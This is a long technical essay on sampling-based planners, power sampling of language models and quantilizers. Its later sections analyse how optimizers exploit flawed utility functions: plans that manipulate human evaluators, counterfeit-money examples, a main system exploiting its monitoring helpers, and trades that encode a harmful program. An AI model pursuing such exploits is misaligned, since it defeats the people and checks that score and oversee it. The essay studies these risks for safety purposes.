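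By 2026, researchers were questioning whether Z was worth learning. FlowRL, a method for training reasoning models, estimates log Z for each question with a small additional network. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random numbers, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.63% to 36.19%. They conclude that the learned Z was mostly noise. The gradient formula helps explain why the replacement did no harm. When a network trains on its own draws, any number that doesn't depend on the particular history has no effect on average. Z matters more when the histories come from another source.

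Their own method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z by averaging U/T − log(q/p) over a batch of responses to the same question. The expected value of this estimate is J/T, which is below log Z by KL(q‖P), so the estimate becomes accurate only as the network approaches the target. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL scored 40.92% on the same benchmarks, compared with 32.48% for GRPO, a widely used method that maximizes reward. A language model rated the variety of solutions at 3.93 out of 5 for GFlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. With a 235-billion-parameter model, GFlowRL scored 83.35% and GRPO scored 82.40%, while FlowRL failed to converge.

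These results don't show that GFlowRL samples from the distribution with the stated temperature. To keep training stable, Liu and colleagues divide log(q/p) by the length of the response. If every response has 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect on the target as dividing T by 1,000. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, such a target is close to the original model's distribution restricted to right answers.

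### A generator rewarded by U/T

DaemonicSigil also considered training a generative adversarial network, or GAN, to replace the world model. A GAN has a generator that produces candidate histories and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. In DaemonicSigil's variant, the generator's reward for each history also includes U(h)/T. (DaemonicSigil expected such a generator to exploit any flaws in U.)

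With a suitable reward, adversarial training has the same objective. If real and generated histories are equally common, a perfect discriminator gives odds of p(h)/q(h) that h is real. If the generator's reward is the logarithm of these odds plus U(h)/T, its average reward is E_q[U(h)]/T − KL(q‖p), which equals J/T. The best generator would then sample from the target distribution, as long as the discriminator stayed close to perfect as the generator changed during training.

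*Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train GANs and similar generators toward the same target without a discriminator for this step. The method moves each generated sample toward the reference data, toward higher reward, and away from the other samples. The generator then learns to produce the moved samples directly. In a two-dimensional test with eight peaks, the method came closer to the target than the alternatives they tried.

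### Errors from capacity and from exploration

The window sampler in the departure example has too little capacity to sample both early and late departures without also sampling rush-hour ones, however long it is trained. A larger network might solve that problem, but the hardness results still apply. A modest-sized network that sampled well for every logical formula would, once trained, solve SAT quickly. Complexity theorists think this is very unlikely, even with unlimited training time.

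A sampler may also have enough capacity but never find the good histories. If the perfect plan in the twenty-choice problem scores 20 and every other plan scores 0, a network that makes twenty independent choices can come very close to the target at T = 1. But if it starts from the uniform prior and trains on its own draws, it will draw the perfect plan only about once in a million tries. Until then every plan it draws has the same score, so the batches contain no information about how to change the weights. With the original scores, which count the right choices, even the first batch contains some.

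### Checking a trained sampler

Designers can estimate J from the sampler's own draws if they can compute the probability of each history under both the network and the prior. The difference in J between two samplers equals T times the difference in their divergence from the target, so designers can tell which sampler is closer without knowing Z. They need Z to measure how far either sampler is from the target.

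A partial check of the sampler is to compute U(h)/T − log(q(h)/p(h)) for each sampled history h. If the sampler is exact, this value is always log Z. If the value varies between draws, the sampler is wrong. The value can still be constant when the sampler misses a group of histories, since every departure in the early window gives 2.92.

The check is stronger when it includes histories that the network didn't generate. In the all-or-nothing problem, the check gives 0 for every plan an untrained network is likely to draw, but 20 for the perfect plan. Testing a known solution, or one found by a different planner, would expose the error. GX-Chen and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the odds between two histories. A GAN usually can't provide q(h), so these checks don't apply to it directly.

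When a problem is small enough for exact sampling, designers can measure both divergences. The average of the check number is below log Z by KL(q‖P) over the sampler's own draws, and above it by KL(P‖q) over draws from the target. For the sampler that uses all 80 minutes, these averages are 1.25 and 4.90, and the true log Z is 3.63.

The planner can correct some of the error with importance resampling, drawing from the trained network instead of the prior and adjusting the weights to match. For the 80-minute sampler, this would remove most of the rush-hour departures. Resampling can't restore late departures to a sampler that never draws them.

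## Markov chains and particle methods

Rejection sampling and best-of-n start afresh with every draw, so they gain nothing from a plan that was almost right. A planner can instead revise the history it already has. A Markov chain method keeps one complete history and repeatedly proposes a change to it, which it then accepts or rejects. A particle method builds many histories in parallel and copies the promising ones as it goes. Neither method needs Z, and both approach the target distribution as the chain gets longer or the number of particles grows. However, getting close may take far more computation than is practical, and it is often impossible to tell from the output whether the method has fallen short.

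### The acceptance rule

Suppose the chain holds history h, and a proposal rule suggests h′ with probability q(h′|h). The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts the suggestion with probability A(h→h′) and otherwise stays at h. A chain that has reached the target distribution P should stay there, and this is guaranteed if the traffic between every pair of histories balances:

P(h) q(h′|h) A(h→h′) = P(h′) q(h|h′) A(h′→h).

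If more proposals would go from h to h′ than back, the planner can accept every move back and only a fraction of the moves forward. That fraction is the ratio of the two flows, so the rule is

A(h→h′) = min(1, P(h′) q(h|h′) / (P(h) q(h′|h))).

Both P(h′) and P(h) contain the factor 1/Z, which cancels:

P(h′)/P(h) = (p(h′)/p(h)) × exp((U(h′) − U(h))/T).

The rule becomes simpler still when the world model makes the proposals. The planner picks a random step, keeps everything before it, and lets the model generate the rest again. The prior probabilities of the old and new endings then appear once in p(h′)/p(h) and once upside down in q(h|h′)/q(h′|h), so they cancel too:

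A(h→h′) = min(1, exp((U(h′) − U(h))/T)).

The chain always accepts a revision that raises utility, and it accepts one that lowers utility by d with probability exp(−d/T). If the world involves chance, a revision can replace bad luck with good luck as easily as it can replace a bad action with a good one, so the chain inherits the target distribution's bias toward lucky outcomes.

In the twenty-choice problem, suppose each proposal reverses one randomly selected choice. At T = 0.2, the chain always accepts a correction and accepts a new mistake 0.7% of the time. Starting from a random plan, it reaches the perfect one after about 60 proposals on average. After 200 proposals, the probability of any event is within 0.1 percentage points of its value under the target distribution. At the same temperature, rejection sampling needs 917,000 draws.

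The chain is fast here because nearly perfect plans also score well. In the all-or-nothing version, only the perfect plan scores, so the chain would move at random and need about a million proposals to find it.

### Two peaks

The mixing time of a chain is the number of steps it takes, from the worst starting point, for the chain's distribution to come within a set distance of the target distribution. It can be extremely long when low-utility histories separate two groups of high-utility ones.

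Suppose twenty towns must each choose which side of the road to drive on, and the utility is the number of towns on the more common side. All left and all right both score 20, and an even split scores 10. The exact planner favors neither side. A Markov chain that starts at all left and changes one town at a time must pass through an even split to reach all right. At T = 1, it reaches the even split after about 250 proposals on average. At T = 0.2, it needs about 6 × 10^16, which would take two years at a billion proposals a second. Rejection sampling at T = 0.2 would need only 458,000 draws on average to produce a sample.

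The chain's output still looks healthy, because its average score is 19.9, the same as the exact planner's. Several runs from random starting points would expose the problem here, since about half would settle on each side. This check fails when one peak is much easier to reach than the other. A proposal that reversed all twenty towns at once would take the chain to the other peak in one step, but designing it requires knowing where that peak is.

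*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) says that importance sampling needs draws that cover the whole target distribution, while a Markov chain doesn't but can get stuck in one part of it.

### Hotter copies

Parallel tempering runs several copies of the chain at different temperatures. The hot copies cross between peaks easily, and from time to time neighboring copies offer to exchange histories. If h₁ is at temperature T₁ and h₂ at T₂, the acceptance rule for the exchange is

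min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U(h₂) − U(h₁)))).

The priors and the normalizing constants of both temperatures cancel. A colder copy always accepts a better history from a hotter one, and sometimes accepts a worse one.

The temperatures must be close enough for exchanges to happen often. In the towns example, a direct exchange between T = 1 and T = 0.2 would succeed about 0.5% of the time. With three more copies at T = 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, every neighboring pair exchanges histories in at least 23% of attempts. The coldest copy then receives histories from both peaks without crossing the gap itself.

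In the all-or-nothing problem, a hot copy searches no better than a cold one, because the utility is already flat everywhere except at the perfect plan.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is the standard particle method. It builds n histories from the beginning:

1. Start with n empty histories of equal weight.
2. Extend each by one step, using the world model.
3. Multiply each weight by exp(r/T), where r is the utility gained in that step.
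4. If the weights have become too uneven, resample. Draw n histories from the current ones with probability proportional to weight, then make all the weights equal again. Good histories now appear several times and poor ones have mostly gone.
5. Repeat until the histories are complete, then pick one with probability proportional to weight.

If a proposal other than the world model extends the histories, step 3 also multiplies each weight by the world model's probability for the added step, divided by the proposal's.

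The usual measure of unevenness in the weights is the effective sample size, which is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Four histories with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 7, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.9. Planners often resample when it falls below half the number of histories.

In the twenty-choice problem at T = 0.2, a hundred partial plans are enough to come very close to the target distribution. At each step, the new choice is right in about half the plans, and resampling replaces the others with copies of these. This takes 2,000 single choices in total, the same number as drawing a hundred complete plans. But copies share a past, so after many rounds of resampling all the survivors may descend from a few early histories, and nothing restores the lost variety.

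### The ideal lookahead function

The running score can be a poor guide to which partial histories to copy. For the traveler choosing between towns A and B, moving to B reduces utility on the first day but increases it later. Resampling after the first day leaves only 27% of the simulated travelers in B, although the target distribution puts 55% there. Later rounds favor those in B and correct the proportions, provided enough of them survived. When all the utility arrives at the end, as with a proof that is either valid or not, the running score doesn't help choose which histories to copy.

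The ideal weight for a partial history takes in everything that could follow:

ψ(partial history) = Σ p(completion | partial history) exp(U/T),

where the sum is over all completions and U is the utility of the whole history. Statisticians call ψ a twist function. It is a normalizing constant for the part of the history that hasn't happened yet, and for an empty history it is simply Z. T log ψ is the soft value, and belief propagation's backward messages compute the same quantity on a tree, which is how the planner found the correct 55% for the traveler.

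With exact twists, a planner could choose each step in proportion to p × ψ, all its histories would have equal weight, and a single particle would be enough. But the twists are as hard to compute as Z. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate them. Errors in the estimates increase the number of particles the method needs, but they don't change the distribution it approaches, because the last step always uses the true utility.

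SMC also gives an unbiased estimate of Z, the product of the average weights from each step. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, so this gives a lower bound on log Z. Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper bound, which requires at least one exact sample from the target distribution. The gap between the bounds is at least as large as the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler and its target, so a small gap shows that the two are close.

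### Sharpening a language model

The closest recent tests of Markov chain and particle methods use the power distribution, which is proportional to p(h)^α with α greater than 1. Here a language model's confidence in a text serves as the utility. Exact sampling from this distribution is intractable in general.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes language models much better at reasoning, but some evidence suggests that it mostly concentrates probability on texts that were already likely under the original model. Researchers therefore became interested in sampling from a sharpened version of the original model, which might give the same improvement without any training.

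In *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with Metropolis–Hastings at α = 4. Their algorithm writes 192 tokens, then attempts ten revisions. Each attempt picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and applies the acceptance rule. The algorithm then writes the next 192 tokens. It writes and rewrites with low-temperature sampling, which raises each token's probability to the power α separately.

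On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Low-temperature sampling without revision reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the chain. The reinforcement learning method GRPO reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the method scored 57.3% and GRPO, trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. The method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

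Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues found a flaw in that implementation (*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, 2026). Each rewrite stops at the current length of the text, so once the chain accepts a shorter text, it can never return to a longer one. In their smallest example, with texts of at most two tokens, the flawed chain settles at a total variation distance of 1/2 from the target distribution.

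They corrected this and added parallel tempering, in which copies of the chain run at several values of α and exchange states. With Qwen3-8B, the method solved 88.0% of MATH500, compared with 85.6% for a single chain that generated as many tokens and 86.0% for the same number of chains without exchanges. On a harder set of competition problems, the figures were 78.3%, 75.3% and 76.7%, respectively. The exchanges added about 0.1% to the running time, since the program only compares probabilities it has already stored.

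### Rollouts and particles

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Markov chain by estimating the twists directly. It shows that the power distribution gives the next token x a probability proportional to p(x)^α × ζ(x), where ζ(x) is the sum of p(completion)^α over every completion that could follow x.

In their example, a model must answer 2 + 2. It starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing the other 60%. It answers correctly with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing, and the only wrong answer is 5. At α = 4, ζ is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.81 for planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.13 for guessing. The model plans 16% of the time under low-temperature sampling, which does not take ζ into account, and 55% of the time under the power distribution, which does.

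A real model has too many possible completions to sum over, so Ji and colleagues compare eight candidates at a time and estimate ζ for each from eight trial continuations. They also correct for the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. On MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this reduced the average time from 2.5 minutes to 13 seconds, and accuracy was 75.8%.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, use 64 particles without lookahead. They prove that sampling at temperature 1/α is the best proposal among those that depend only on the text so far. With this proposal, each step multiplies a text's weight by the sum of p(v)^α over all next tokens v, whichever token is drawn. At α = 4, this factor is 1 when one token has probability 1, and 1/8 when two tokens have probability 1/2 each. A text that passes through three such even choices has 1/512 of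 the weight of one that passes through none, so the weights soon become very uneven. To slow this down, Azizi and colleagues raise the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first hundred tokens.

Their comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, covers all three samplers:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | Time on MATH500, relative to ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 64.0% | 1.00 |
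| Low temperature | 62.8% | 72.0% | 1.24 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 76.2% | 28.30 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 70.8% | 75.6% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 78.1% | 1.61 |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | not given |

The time for Scalable Power Sampling comes from its own paper. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because test conditions can matter more than the choice of sampler. Karan and Du report 32.9% on HumanEval for ordinary sampling with this model, about half of the 64.0% in the table.

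### Did the samplers reach the target?

The usual explanation for these results is that the samplers approximate the power distribution and that this distribution favors correct reasoning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested both parts of this explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* and found problems with each.

In the Metropolis–Hastings chain, the old and new versions of a text often differ by tens of nats in log probability. With gaps that large, the acceptance rule is almost deterministic, and as α rises the chain becomes a search that moves only to more probable texts and then stalls. The rollout method averages terms of the form p(completion)^(α−1). At α = 4, a completion that is 10 nats more probable than another counts e^30, or about 10^13, times as much, so the average depends on the single most probable completion.

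Power-SMC had too few effective particles. With 64 particles at α = 4, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 should make the output texts much more probable, but their log probabilities stayed in nearly the same narrow range.

If the samplers succeed by keeping probable texts, a simpler rule should work as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts in parallel at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable texts and copied them to get back to 16. This rule uses no weights and doesn't target a particular distribution. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

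They then asked whether a better approximation would give better answers. Their method, Power-RLOO, trains a network on the KL-regularized objective with the power distribution as its target. Training starts from low-temperature sampling, so the added weights only have to learn the effect of ζ. They trained the network for 200 steps at each of four values of α, ending at 4. As α rose, the network's outputs became more probable.

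The table gives the percentage of correct answers at α = 4. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. "Best of n" picks the finished text with the highest average log probability per token.

| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Best of n | Select and copy | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH500 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 | collapsed |
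| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GPQA | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 31.9 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1 | 36.5 | 32.6 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.4 | 28.7 | 26.5 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

Power-RLOO was the best method on the Qwen model trained to follow instructions. On the Phi model, it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500 and about one point above it on GPQA. On the base model, it collapsed to very short outputs, and Talwar and colleagues report no score.

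They attribute the collapse to the power distribution itself. The probability of a long text is a product of many factors below 1, so a short text is usually far more probable. Suppose a model gives up at once one time in a million, and otherwise writes one of 10^18 equally likely solutions. At α = 4, giving up has a weight of 10^(−24), and all the solutions together have a weight of about 10^(−54), so an exact sampler would almost always give up. The approximate samplers scored well on the base model partly because they never got that close to their target distribution. Karan and Du's outputs on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary outputs.

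### Accuracy is weak evidence

A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a sampler has reached its target distribution. The select-and-copy rule has no target distribution, yet it scored about as well as Power-SMC on MATH500. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a faster version of Karan and Du's chain that concentrates its revisions where the model is uncertain. They deliberately leave out a term that the exact acceptance rule requires. The outputs of the variant that can revise the whole text drifted towards more probable texts than the ordinary chain's, but its accuracy on MATH500 was still significantly higher over eight repeated runs.

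Even an exact sampler might not improve accuracy. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that as α rises, the average of any feature of the text changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log probability. Accuracy therefore improves only if correct answers to a question tend to be more probable than wrong ones. Across six benchmarks, they found this relationship weak and inconsistent among answers to the same question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* and choose a different α for each question.

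Talwar and colleagues' study is limited to three models, two of them versions of the same one, and two benchmarks. All training used a single random seed, and texts could be at most 1,564 tokens long, about half the limit in Karan and Du's experiments. With 500 questions, chance can easily shift a score near 70% by two points, so most of the differences on MATH500 are too small to interpret. On GPQA, the select-and-copy rule did worse than Power-SMC with all three models, so it isn't a general substitute for Power-SMC. Best of n, however, did slightly better than Power-SMC on that benchmark.

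It is also uncertain how close Power-RLOO came to the power distribution. As with other networks trained on this objective, a falling loss shows progress but not the remaining distance, and it can't reveal a group of texts that the network never writes. The power distribution would be expected to produce the collapse seen on the base model, but a network stuck in a small part of that distribution could behave the same way.

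The evidence that Power-SMC missed its target is more direct because it doesn't rely on accuracy. The plot showing that the outputs barely respond to α covers only one model and one MATH500 question. But Azizi and colleagues had measured a milder form of the same loss of variety with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When their sampler resampled, the effective sample size averaged about 18 out of 64, and the new texts descended from about 13 of the old ones. Without the gradual rise in α, the effective sample size had already fallen to 14.5 at the first check, after 64 tokens.

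## Whether the approximations find plans that are scored too highly by mistake

A utility function can give a history a far higher score than it deserves. For example, a utility function meant to reward earning money might rate counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. At a low temperature, the exact planner favors such mis-scored histories because it selects by score alone. The main disagreement in the LessWrong thread that introduced ThermodynamicBot was whether an approximate planner would find them too.

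### Ten thousand faces

cfoster0 described an agent that learns to generate histories from its past successes. It draws some candidates, scores them and picks a good one. Most candidates will resemble histories that worked out well before, and U is probably fairly accurate for those. On this view, U can have serious flaws elsewhere without doing much harm. A better generator also reduces the danger, because the agent needs fewer candidates to find a good one.

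The analogy was to a classifier that scores images by how much they look like faces. Some images that look nothing like a face can get extremely high scores, and sampling in proportion to exponentiated scores would find them. But cfoster0 bet that if a generative model trained on photographs of faces produced 10,000 images and the classifier picked the top five, all five would be faces. Images that fool the classifier would score higher, but the model almost never produces one. Nobody in the thread ran the experiment.

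DaemonicSigil made the same prediction but thought it applied to a different kind of planner. ThermodynamicBot-F, which uses belief propagation, efficiently gives the same result as a search through every history, including the bad ones. ThermodynamicBot-N, whose neural network approximates the calculation, would miss some bad plans, but it would miss good ones for the same reason. Training the network further should make it better at finding both. The approximation would be safe only if its errors happened to cancel the flaws in U, and DaemonicSigil saw no reason to expect that.

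### Turner's case against searching everything

cfoster0 also quoted Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who rejects a search through all plans even as an ideal to aim for. Turner's argument relies on the optimizer's curse: if an agent picks the highest of many uncertain estimates, that estimate is probably too high. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The top score among 100 plans is then too high by 2.5 on average, and the top score among 10,000 by 3.9.

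In a large enough space of plans, some will exploit the evaluator's worst weaknesses. If a panel of people scored the plans, some long sequence of actions would confuse or manipulate them into giving it an enormous score. The designers would then have to spend effort protecting the utility function from their own planner. Turner considers this wasteful as well as dangerous, and recommends excluding large parts of the search space and deciding which plans are worth thinking about.

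One objection is that an AI that doesn't look for the best plan would lose to one that does. Turner thinks the opposite is true, because an agent that considers fewer plans uses its resources better.

DaemonicSigil agreed that it is foolish to run a search that will kill you if it succeeds, but found this advice unhelpful because it doesn't specify which parts of the search space to exclude. Anyone who could recognize the bad plans in advance would be halfway to solving the alignment problem. An agent that skips plans to save time won't automatically skip the bad ones, and DaemonicSigil couldn't see how to exclude bad plans from belief propagation without making the algorithm more complicated.

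When quoting Turner, cfoster0 added that planners which try to approximate an exhaustive search would be impractical, so capable agents are unlikely to use them. DaemonicSigil doubted this, since it makes sense to integrate planning closely with the world model. They left that question open.

### One bad plan in a million

We can test both positions on the twenty-choice problem. Suppose an error in the utility function gives one plan a score of 100, although only ten of its choices are right. All the other scores are correct, so the perfect plan still scores 20.

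At T = 1, the mis-scored plan has a weight of e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. The other plans have a combined weight of 2.55 × 10^11, so the exact planner picks one of them about once in 10^32 decisions. Raising the temperature doesn't help much, because T must be above about 6.5 before the planner picks the mis-scored plan less than half the time, and at that temperature the other plans average 10.8 right choices, barely better than random.

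Best-of-10,000 picks the mis-scored plan whenever it appears in the batch, which happens in 0.95% of decisions. Otherwise, it returns a plan with about 18 right choices. But over 100 independent decisions, it has a 61% chance of picking the mis-scored plan at least once.

Rejection sampling depends on the bound U*, the highest score the planner allows for:

| Method | Chance of the mis-scored plan | Mean number of right choices | Mean number of draws |
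|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the prior | 0.0001% | 10.0 | 1 |
| Best of 10,000 | 0.95% | 18.0 | 10,000 |
| Rejection sampling, T = 1, U* = 20 | 0.19% | 14.6 | 1,990 |
| Rejection sampling, T = 1, U* = 100 | Nearly 100% | 10.0 | 1,048,576 |

With U* = 100, rejection sampling is exact, so it picks the mis-scored plan. With U* = 20, it treats every score above 20 as 20, so the mis-scored plan is only as likely as the perfect one. This works because the designers know that no plan can really be worth more than 20.

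The size of the error affects how often the exact planner picks the mis-scored plan, but not how often best-of-n does if the plan's score is still higher than any correct score. If the plan scored 21 instead of 100, which is still higher than any correct score, the exact planner at T = 1 would pick it only 0.51% of the time, while best-of-10,000 would still pick it 0.95% of the time. The exact planner picks the plan half the time when the plan's score is 26.3 at T = 1, or 20.03 at T = 0.2.

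### Bits of optimization

DaemonicSigil suggested using bits to measure how hard a planner searches. Each extra bit lets the search narrow the prior to half as large a fraction, so picking the best of n draws uses log₂ n bits. For 10,000 draws this is 13.3 bits, which DaemonicSigil rounded up to 14. If it takes b bits of search for the generator to produce a history that U scores too highly, designers can safely use slightly fewer than b.

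In the twenty-choice problem, the mis-scored plan is one of 2^20, so finding it takes 20 bits. Best-of-10,000 falls 6.7 bits short, so it finds the plan about 1% of the time (2^(−6.7)). But "slightly fewer" isn't a large enough margin, because a planner one bit short, with 524,288 draws, would still find the plan 39% of the time.

Repeated decisions also use up the margin. A hundred decisions add log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is almost the whole shortfall. To keep the total risk over 100 decisions below 1%, the planner could draw only about 100 plans per decision. The best of 100 plans averages 15.5 right choices, about two and a half fewer than the best of 10,000.

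The number of bits needed to find a wrongly scored plan depends on how common such plans are under the prior, not on the size of the problem. Suppose a flaw in U affects every plan that contains a certain pattern of ten choices. About one plan in 1,024 contains the pattern, so ten bits are enough to find one, and a batch of 10,000 almost always includes some. This is true whether the plan has a hundred choices or a thousand. Designers can count the planner's draws, but they usually don't know how often the prior produces errors they haven't discovered.

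A good generator makes a large difference, as cfoster0 argued. Suppose it has learned from past successes to get each choice right 90% of the time. It then produces the mis-scored plan, with its ten wrong choices, about once in 29 billion draws. It produces the perfect plan 12% of the time, so the best of 50 draws is perfect in 99.8% of decisions.

That protection comes from the small number of draws as well as from the generator. An exact planner that used the same generator as its prior at T = 1 would still pick the mis-scored plan, with odds of more than 10^24 to 1. The better prior makes that plan about 30,000 times less likely, but the error favors it over the perfect plan by a much larger factor, e^80.

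The generator also gives little protection against bad plans that resemble good ones. Suppose the mis-scored plan has nineteen right choices and one fatal mistake. The generator draws it 1.35% of the time, so a batch of 50 includes it in 49% of decisions.

If only the perfect plan and the mis-scored one score above zero, limiting the search protects the agent mainly by making it miss both plans. Under the uniform prior, the two plans are equally rare, so the chance that a batch of any size contains the perfect plan but not the mis-scored one never exceeds 25%. In the original problem, the planner can stop well before 20 bits because plans with 17 or 18 right choices are much more common than the mis-scored plan.

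### Improving the sampler

DaemonicSigil's claim about ThermodynamicBot-F holds in the twenty-choice problem. The scoring error depends on all twenty choices, but the planner can handle it with one extra yes-or-no variable that records whether the plan has matched the mis-scored one so far. Belief propagation then needs about 80 multiplications to select the mis-scored plan, with the same near certainty as a search through all million plans. This works only if the utility function has a structure the algorithm can use. If high scores depended on the choices in an irregular way, good plans and mis-scored ones could both be as hard to find as solutions to a logic puzzle.

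A Markov chain finds the error much more slowly. If it changes one choice at a time at T = 1, it takes about 8 million proposals on average to reach the mis-scored plan, because it spends most of its time among plans with more right choices. Once it reaches that plan, it practically never leaves. Parallel tempering, which helps a chain move between separate groups of good plans, also helps it find the mis-scored one. A copy hot enough that the scores don't affect its moves would reach the plan in about a million proposals and could then pass it to the colder copies.

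A trained network that makes twenty independent choices can avoid a mis-scored plan even though its training objective favors that plan. If training never samples the plan, each choice is right 73% of the time, and J, the expected utility minus T times the KL divergence from the prior, is 12.4. If training samples the plan and the network learns to repeat it, J rises to 86.1. The better-behaved network is thus about 74 nats from its target distribution, and improving it by the usual measure would mean teaching it to pick the mis-scored plan.

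cfoster0 and DaemonicSigil also disagreed about how much a trained network learns about flaws it has never encountered. They discussed actor-critic agents, which have one network that acts and another, the critic, that scores the results. cfoster0 argued that an actor which never produced counterfeit money in training got no reinforcement for it, so it won't particularly want to produce any. The actor follows habits that earned good scores in the past and doesn't search for whatever the critic would score highest.

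DaemonicSigil replied that when training sends gradients through the critic, the actor learns how the score would change if its behavior changed slightly. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the actor may learn to value blueness. In a new place with a bucket of blue paint, it might paint the diamonds it has. An actor trained only on the scores of its own attempts gets much less of this information, but needs many more attempts to learn a task.

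*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, discusses a similar danger for AI systems that help train or monitor another system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if it has more computation to develop an exploit. A helper whose output has little to do with the main system's goal, such as a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings, is at less risk.

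### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the danger directly. It takes a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's 2016 paper, gives the main result, which is that the expected harm from relying on the quantilizer is at most 10 times that from relying on the base distribution if q is 0.1, and at most 100 times if q is 0.01.

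The proof is short. Picking at random from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action in that group by 1/q and reduces that of every other action to zero. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the average cost therefore satisfies

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a),

where p is the base distribution and P is the quantilizer's. The designers don't need to know what the cost is. They only need to know that the base distribution rarely causes it.

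With q = 0.01 and the uniform prior, a quantilizer picks the mis-scored plan in the twenty-choice problem once in about 10,500 decisions. If that plan causes 1,000 units of damage, the expected damage is about 0.095 units per decision, exactly 100 times that of a random plan. The planner can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 plans and picking one at random from the top 100. It still finds the mis-scored plan in 0.95% of batches, but selects it in only 1% of those batches.

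Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any rule that satisfies the cost bound for every possible cost. Best-of-100 satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, because 100 draws can't raise any plan's probability more than a hundredfold. It averages 15.5 right choices, slightly fewer than the quantilizer's 15.7.

The bound is weaker over a series of decisions. Two separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely, so the expected damage from that pair can also rise by a factor of 10,000. If each action causes its own damage and the damages add up, the hundredfold limit still applies to the total. But sometimes the damage depends on the combination of actions. For example, a trading program that buys or sells one share each minute could encode a harmful computer program in its pattern of trades, although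 each trade looks ordinary. Applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence restores the original bound, but then the planner must sample and rank whole sequences.

MIRI's announcement describes another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions in the base distribution often have very high or very low expected utility. A person's actions might cause great harm and great benefit that cancel out on average. The quantilizer could make the harm 100 times as likely without keeping the benefit that offset it. The results also depend on the base distribution, and Turner doubts that any top fraction of a uniform distribution over plans contains mostly good ones. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

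### When a small divergence gives no protection

The quantilizer's bound limits the ratio P(h)/p(h) for every history. A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker, because it limits only the average logarithm of that ratio. A planner can make a very rare history vastly more likely and still have a small divergence if it chooses that history only occasionally.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how serious this can be. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the real worth and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

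e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

When scores drawn from the prior are heavy-tailed, a planner can achieve any average score with a KL divergence from the prior arbitrarily close to zero. It can choose outputs with scores above some large t slightly more often than the prior does, with a probability of about c/t, which adds at least c to the average score. As t grows, the planner chooses these outputs more rarely, and the divergence shrinks to zero.

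Suppose the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) for any x above 1. The two planners below differ only in how extreme their errors are:

| Errors the planner favors | Probability under the prior | Probability under the planner | Average error added | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
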